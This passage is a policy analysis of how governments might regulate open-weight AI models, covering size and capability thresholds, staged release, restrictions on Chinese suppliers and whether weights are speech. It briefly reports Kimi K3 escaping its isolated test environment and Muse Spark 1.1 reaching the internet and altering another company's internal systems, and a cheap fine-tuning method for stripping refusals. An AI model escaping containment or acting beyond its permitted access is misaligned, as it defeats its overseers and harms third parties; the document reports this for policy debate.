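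| Large number of users | Hard to tell | Easier to tell | Nobody can count people who run a model at home |

A parameter count is the only one of these tests that reliably separates the two models by tier. It is also easy to check once the weights are public, because anyone can count the parameters in the file. The computing power used in training is harder to verify, because outsiders depend on what the developer discloses.

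But a parameter count does not measure how dangerous a model is. Sexual deepfakes come mostly from image models small enough to run on a personal computer, which a size limit would exempt. The limit would also need to change as personal computers gain memory and as small models catch up with larger ones, which has typically taken months.

Capability tests come closer to what legislators worry about. For example, a law could require more care with any model that can carry out a long attack on a computer network, whatever its size. But capability is hard to measure reliably. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Moonshot reports a score of 24.7 for Qwen3-235B-A22B without step-by-step reasoning, while Alibaba reports 81.5 for the same model on the same competition with reasoning turned on. Kimi K2 scored 49.5, so it could rank above or below the Qwen model depending on whether the Qwen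 model's reasoning is on. On a coding test, Kimi K2 scored 65.8 and the Qwen model 34.4, both without extended reasoning.

Tests before release would also have to cover versions fine-tuned to remove refusals, as the *International AI Safety Report* recommends. Such testing takes more work than checking a model's training compute, so compute could still help decide which models to test first. The AI Act already works partly this way. It presumes that models above a compute threshold have high-impact capabilities, and it lets the Commission designate capable models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

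A threshold based on developer size spares small firms from expensive duties, but it classifies the company rather than the model. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, while Moonshot was a young start-up when it released Kimi K2. The same weights would be equally easy to misuse whichever company published them. A revenue limit is useful when combined with another test, to decide which developers can afford an extensive evaluation.

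A threshold based on the number of users works well for hosted models, because hosts can count accounts and requests. Kimi K2 would be fairly easy to assess, since most people reach it through a host. The test becomes less accurate the more privately people can run a model. For Qwen3-32B, a regulator could look up downloads, but automated systems inflate that figure, and each copy can serve one person or a thousand.

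Legislators could use a model's capability to decide whether it needs special treatment, and the memory it needs to decide who should be responsible for it. If Kimi K2 could help with a serious attack, they could place duties on both its developer and the hosts most users depend on. For Qwen3-32B, the developer would have to do nearly all the work before publishing the weights, because many of its users would never need a host.

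## Should the release of capable open weights be restricted?

People in the debate over open weights mostly take one of four positions. Some want governments to test or license capable models before release. Others want developers to release the riskiest models in stages. A third group would leave release unrestricted and regulate what people do with the models. American policy in 2026 has mostly followed the fourth position, which is to discourage the use of models from particular suppliers, mainly Chinese ones.

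### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence of marginal risk, watch for agreed warning signs and be ready to act.

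The export rule of January 2025, which the government soon abandoned, exempted published weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish more of them. In 2026 the government began to intervene, but mainly with closed models. Weeks after the June order against Claude Fable 5, White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had individually approved, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). The White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models apparently leave out open weights, so a developer that sells access to its model can face more scrutiny than one that lets anyone download it.

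### Test or license before release

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that this exemption makes no sense. He calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but thinks any reason to supervise safety work on closed models applies to open ones too, because publishing the weights is a separate business decision that does not reduce a model's risks.

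One of his examples is Kimi K3, which escaped from the isolated environment where researchers were testing it but did not break into anyone else's systems. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model, reached the internet after a testing company set up its environment incorrectly, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, about four weeks after it began offering the model through an API. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which the government's review would apparently not cover.

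The Kimi incident suggests that open-weight models can do things their testers did not intend, as closed models have, so a review that looks for such behaviour has reason to include both. But the incident is not evidence that publishing weights caused any harm, and MacCarthy gives few details of what happened.

Critics object that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. Reviewers can answer this objection by testing a version whose refusals have already been removed, as the *International AI Safety Report* recommends. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to do this through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI can still block such a job.

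*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a stricter system in which a developer would need government approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer it through an API. The paper compares this with the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. The comparison does not hold after approval, because a regulator can ground a dangerous aircraft but cannot recall published weights. The regulator would therefore have to judge an open-weight model correctly the first time.

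MacCarthy accepts that a review needs the power to ban models that fail. The journalist Tony Peng, whom he quotes, objects that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that a ban could reach model hubs and cloud companies, and that driving a model underground would keep it away from ordinary users. He adds that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws.

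This answer is fairly convincing about casual users but much less so about determined ones. Moonshot also does not need American permission to publish a model, so people might download the weights before any American test. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to seek China's cooperation and to require that models pass its tests before being sold on the American market. That would give Chinese companies with American customers a reason to comply, but a developer that mainly wanted its models to spread might publish anyway.

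### Release in stages

*Beyond the binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe, rather than choosing between publishing it and keeping it closed. Most models could remain free to download. The table lists the steps the report describes and the main weakness of each.

| Step | Who gets access | Main weakness |
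|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Nobody can reverse it |
| Verified download | Researchers whose credentials the developer has checked | One recipient can leak the file |
| Sandbox, a controlled environment for experiments | Researchers, who use the model without receiving its weights | Somebody has to pay for and supervise it |
| No open release | Nobody outside the developer's own services | Outsiders cannot study or adapt the weights |

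National AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds between these steps. A developer could make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its model is safe enough for a particular kind of release.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, mainly argues that voluntary decisions about release are inconsistent. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Common standards would prevent one company from publishing what another considers too dangerous. But a higher combined score does not show that R1 was equally useful for making weapons, and the think tank acknowledges that the benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed tests.

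Meta set a precedent for verified downloads when it offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and the models leaked about a week later. The think tank instead cites medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check who receives data and how they store it. Stricter checks might have prevented the LLaMA leak, but a leaked model would be useful to far more people than a leaked set of medical records. A sandbox avoids this risk, but it also removes much of what people want from open weights, such as offline use and a copy that nobody can withdraw.

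Some developers already stage their releases in a simpler way, by launching a model before they release its weights. Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after its launch, which gave outsiders some time to test it first. That might be enough for automated hacking tests, but not for anything like the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier.

The Centre for Future Generations accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them.

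### Leave release free and regulate use

Lambert opposes American restrictions on Chinese open models, partly because they would leave American defenders with worse tools than attackers elsewhere. He expects any ban to be a "shadow ban", in which companies stop using the models because officials hint at punishment without saying what is illegal.

Lambert's July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, also gives reasons to expect China to keep producing strong models. China's president, Xi Jinping, had just committed to openness as a strategy, and the makers of LongCat, a Chinese model, say they trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Lambert also thinks distillation from American models matters less than critics claim, because developers now make most of their progress through reinforcement learning. That can involve tens of millions of attempts at tasks,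 and paying a leading closed model to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. If he is right, restricting American developers and users cannot keep a capability out of circulation while another country can train and publish similar models.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction can move a problem to where fewer people can see it. If people lose access to open models and have no supervised alternative, some will use unofficial copies and others will turn to foreign hosts that regulators cannot inspect. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

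These examples show that people evade controls, but not that controls make matters worse overall. Showing that would require comparing the activity that moved out of regulators' sight with the activity that stopped. The examples also concern chips and public AI services, so they are only indirect evidence about a ban on publishing weights. Gomes thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more people where regulators can see them, and he does not claim that every restriction backfires.

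In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) favours wide release combined with chips that can report what they are running. Such chips will not be common for years, and current proposals would exempt gaming cards. Stout also says that policymakers keep regulating the wrong thing. Regulating use instead would depend on somebody being able to detect it, which is much harder on a laptop than on a hosting company's servers.

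The argument about other countries is persuasive when a Chinese company has already published a similar model. It is weaker when an American developer is ahead of everyone else, because keeping its weights private would deny them to attackers until a competitor caught up.

### Discourage particular suppliers

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China set out the case against Chinese models in a joint report on 20 November. They compare the models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think models could be even harder to replace, because companies can alter and rename them and build them into other products.

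They found that American companies use Chinese models widely, mostly because of their price, performance and adaptability, and that no American open-weight model competes on the same terms. They fear that China wants foreign companies to depend on its models and may later raise prices or restrict access. They recommend steps such as building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use and punishing illicit distillation.

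The report's foreword also says that an unnamed American developer found the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete attacks on software flaws, about five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. That lag would be slightly shorter than the six or seven months estimated earlier. However, the developer competes with Zhipu, and the government's own testers said only that the model was the most capable open-weight one at hacking. The foreword also cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If correct, those reports add to the evidence that criminals use open models for serious attacks, though the attacker might have managed with another model.

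So far the government has done less than these warnings might suggest:

- **Trade restrictions.** The Commerce Department examined whether to put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies named, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Zhipu was already on it. By mid-October the department had added no open-weight developers over distillation, as Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports.
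- **Procurement bans.** A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A Senate defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named companies, including versions that others have fine-tuned, quantised or merged. Zhou describes both as proposals that had not become law.
- **Sanctions.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. It had not done so by November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.
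- **Disclosure.** The Straits Times also reports that officials have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear how much support the idea had.

The disclosure rule would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American providers that keep its data separate, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. This arrangement addresses the worry that customers' messages will reach China, but not the committees' worries about dependence or about hidden behaviour that ordinary tests might miss.

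The industry letter described earlier raises a wider objection to broad limits on open models. According to MacCarthy, NVIDIA and a new group called the Little Tech Association argued in a related campaign that open models increase competition and let small firms adapt AI to their own needs. The letter's signatories have money at stake, but so do the closed developers that would gain if their cheaper competitors disappeared. MacCarthy thinks the campaign went too far, because it helped to free open models from safety reviews as well as bans.

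Restrictions on Chinese suppliers do little about misuse in general, because fraudsters will ignore disclosure requirements and will not be bidding for federal contracts. The restrictions make more sense for protecting government systems and reducing dependence on China.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. No court seems to have decided whether it protects model weights.

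The closest court cases concern software. In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. He sued, and in 1999 an appeals court ruled that his source code was protected speech because cryptographers use such code to explain ideas to one another. The court did not extend this to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. It later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never took place, so it does not bind other courts. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

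Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are more like object code than source code, because a programmer can read source code but even an expert cannot learn much by reading billions of numbers. Publishing weights conveys information about the model only in the way that handing someone a padlock conveys information about padlocks. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who publishes weights as a political protest. A restriction might also interfere with people's right to use models to express themselves, though he notes that most people use hosted models and do not need the weights.

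Others disagree. An article in Lawfare describes language models as "pure speech", which would subject restrictions to the strictest test the courts apply. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post with almost the same title as Gomes's paper, says that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech. The DVD ruling shows that this is an overstatement.

If a court decided that a restriction affected speech only indirectly, it would probably apply a more lenient test. The government would need an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and a rule that restricted speech no more than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have met this test. The bill would have restricted models that could help cause mass casualties, whatever opinions they expressed.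 A restriction would probably fail the test if the regulator rejected every application unread or set standards that nobody could meet.

A licensing scheme would have the best chance of surviving a challenge if it had these features:

- **A new law.** Mark and Scher expect courts to require clear authority from Congress for such a major policy.
- **Narrow, published criteria.** These should concern dangerous abilities and leave officials little room to punish opinions they dislike.
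- **Quick decisions and prompt access to a court.** In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required both and put the burden of proof on the censor.
- **A fair procedure.** Developers should know what they have to show and be able to contest a refusal.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any regulation of model weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That seems prudent, because the regulation could then survive whichever way the courts decide. However, Mark and Scher worry that the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. They also think the government would find it much harder to justify a ban on publishing AI research, because it would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

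The June order against Anthropic had few of these features. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, complained that the government had told the public neither the specific threat nor the law it relied on. According to SAN, a company that lost access sued. But the government soon reversed its decision on Fable 5, so the case may end without settling the larger question.

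### Political freedom and national control

The newsletter called the June order a "kill switch" like those that repressive governments have used on the internet. The possibility of such orders is also an argument for open weights, because a government cannot order a company to switch off a copy on a dissident's laptop. Criminals get the same protection, and how much of their activity a society should tolerate to protect dissidents depends partly on how much it trusts its government.

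A downloaded model can still influence its users politically. The House committees warn that a model reflects the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. This influence is easier to address in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because outsiders can test a fixed copy and retrain it, though most users will do neither.

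For many governments, the main concern is dependence on foreign companies. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Countries without such clusters cannot train an advanced model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Cheap APIs make AI less expensive to use, but countries that rely on them still depend on foreign companies.

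These countries get only partial control from open weights. They can keep the model they have, but they rely on somebody abroad to publish the next one, and China's draft export rules would give its government more say over whether that happens. A strict American licensing system could have the same effect on countries that rely on American models.

### How long would each approach delay misuse?

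None of the four approaches can delay the misuse of abilities that published models already have. For new abilities, the delay depends on the model's size and on who else can publish a similar one. The table gives rough estimates based on the lags described earlier.

| Approach | Cloud-scale model | Laptop model | Phone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or licensing in the United States only | About six or seven months if the model matches the best closed ones, and none if a foreign model is already as good | The developer's lead over foreign competitors, probably months at most | The same as for a laptop model |
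| Testing or licensing that China also enforces | Potentially years, if both countries keep enforcing it | Shorter, because more developers in other countries can build small models | Also shorter, though phone models are usually the last to gain an ability |
| Staged release | Until someone leaks a copy or a competitor publishes | The same, but a leaked copy needs no special hardware | The same as for a laptop model |
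| Free release with rules on use | None, though hosts can block some misuse from the first day | None | None, except through apps and devices that a company controls |
| Disclosure and procurement rules for Chinese models | None | None | None |

A six-month delay helps more against some threats than others. If a model can find new flaws in software, its developer could give it to security teams first, and they could fix many of the flaws before attackers had a similar model. The delay would do much less about sexual deepfakes, because the models that make them are already on people's computers.

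Limits on computing power may cause longer delays than any rule about publication. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a source saying that America's new rule on rented chips could push Zhipu's GLM-5.5 from November 2026 into early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Small models distilled from those cloud-scale releases would also come later.

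These are forecasts from unnamed people, and the rule took effect only on 19 November, so it may not explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. Chinese chips could also fill part of the gap. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is a critical year for finding out whether they can support long training runs. A chip shortage also delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

### Facts and values

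Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could settle. Lambert and the House committees disagree about how much Chinese models owe to distillation. Anthropic says its new defences cut the reasoning that outsiders can extract from its models by 90% to 99%, according to Zhou. If other American companies adopted similar defences and Chinese models kept improving at the same rate, Lambert's view would look stronger. The new chip restrictions could themselves slow progress, so researchers would have to allow for them.

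Nobody has yet measured how many people would stop using a banned model and how many would move to a less visible copy. Data from hubs and hosts before and after a ban would help test MacCarthy's claim that a ban would deter ordinary users and Gomes's claim that it would displace them. A ban could also deter some users and displace others. Laboratory trials with newer models would also narrow the disagreement over biological weapons.

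Better evidence would not settle who should bear the burden of proof. The NTIA wanted evidence of risk before the government restricted releases, while the Centre for Future Generations wants evidence of safety before a developer publishes a powerful model, because waiting for proof of harm could be a serious mistake. Two people could agree that a release had a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster and still disagree about whether its everyday benefits justified that risk.

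A test score cannot show how much privacy people should have on their own computers, or whether a poorer country should accept less control over its technology so that others face less danger. MacCarthy and Lambert both oppose banning Chinese models as a group, but they could agree on every fact about Kimi K3 and still disagree about whether a government should have the power to block the next model.
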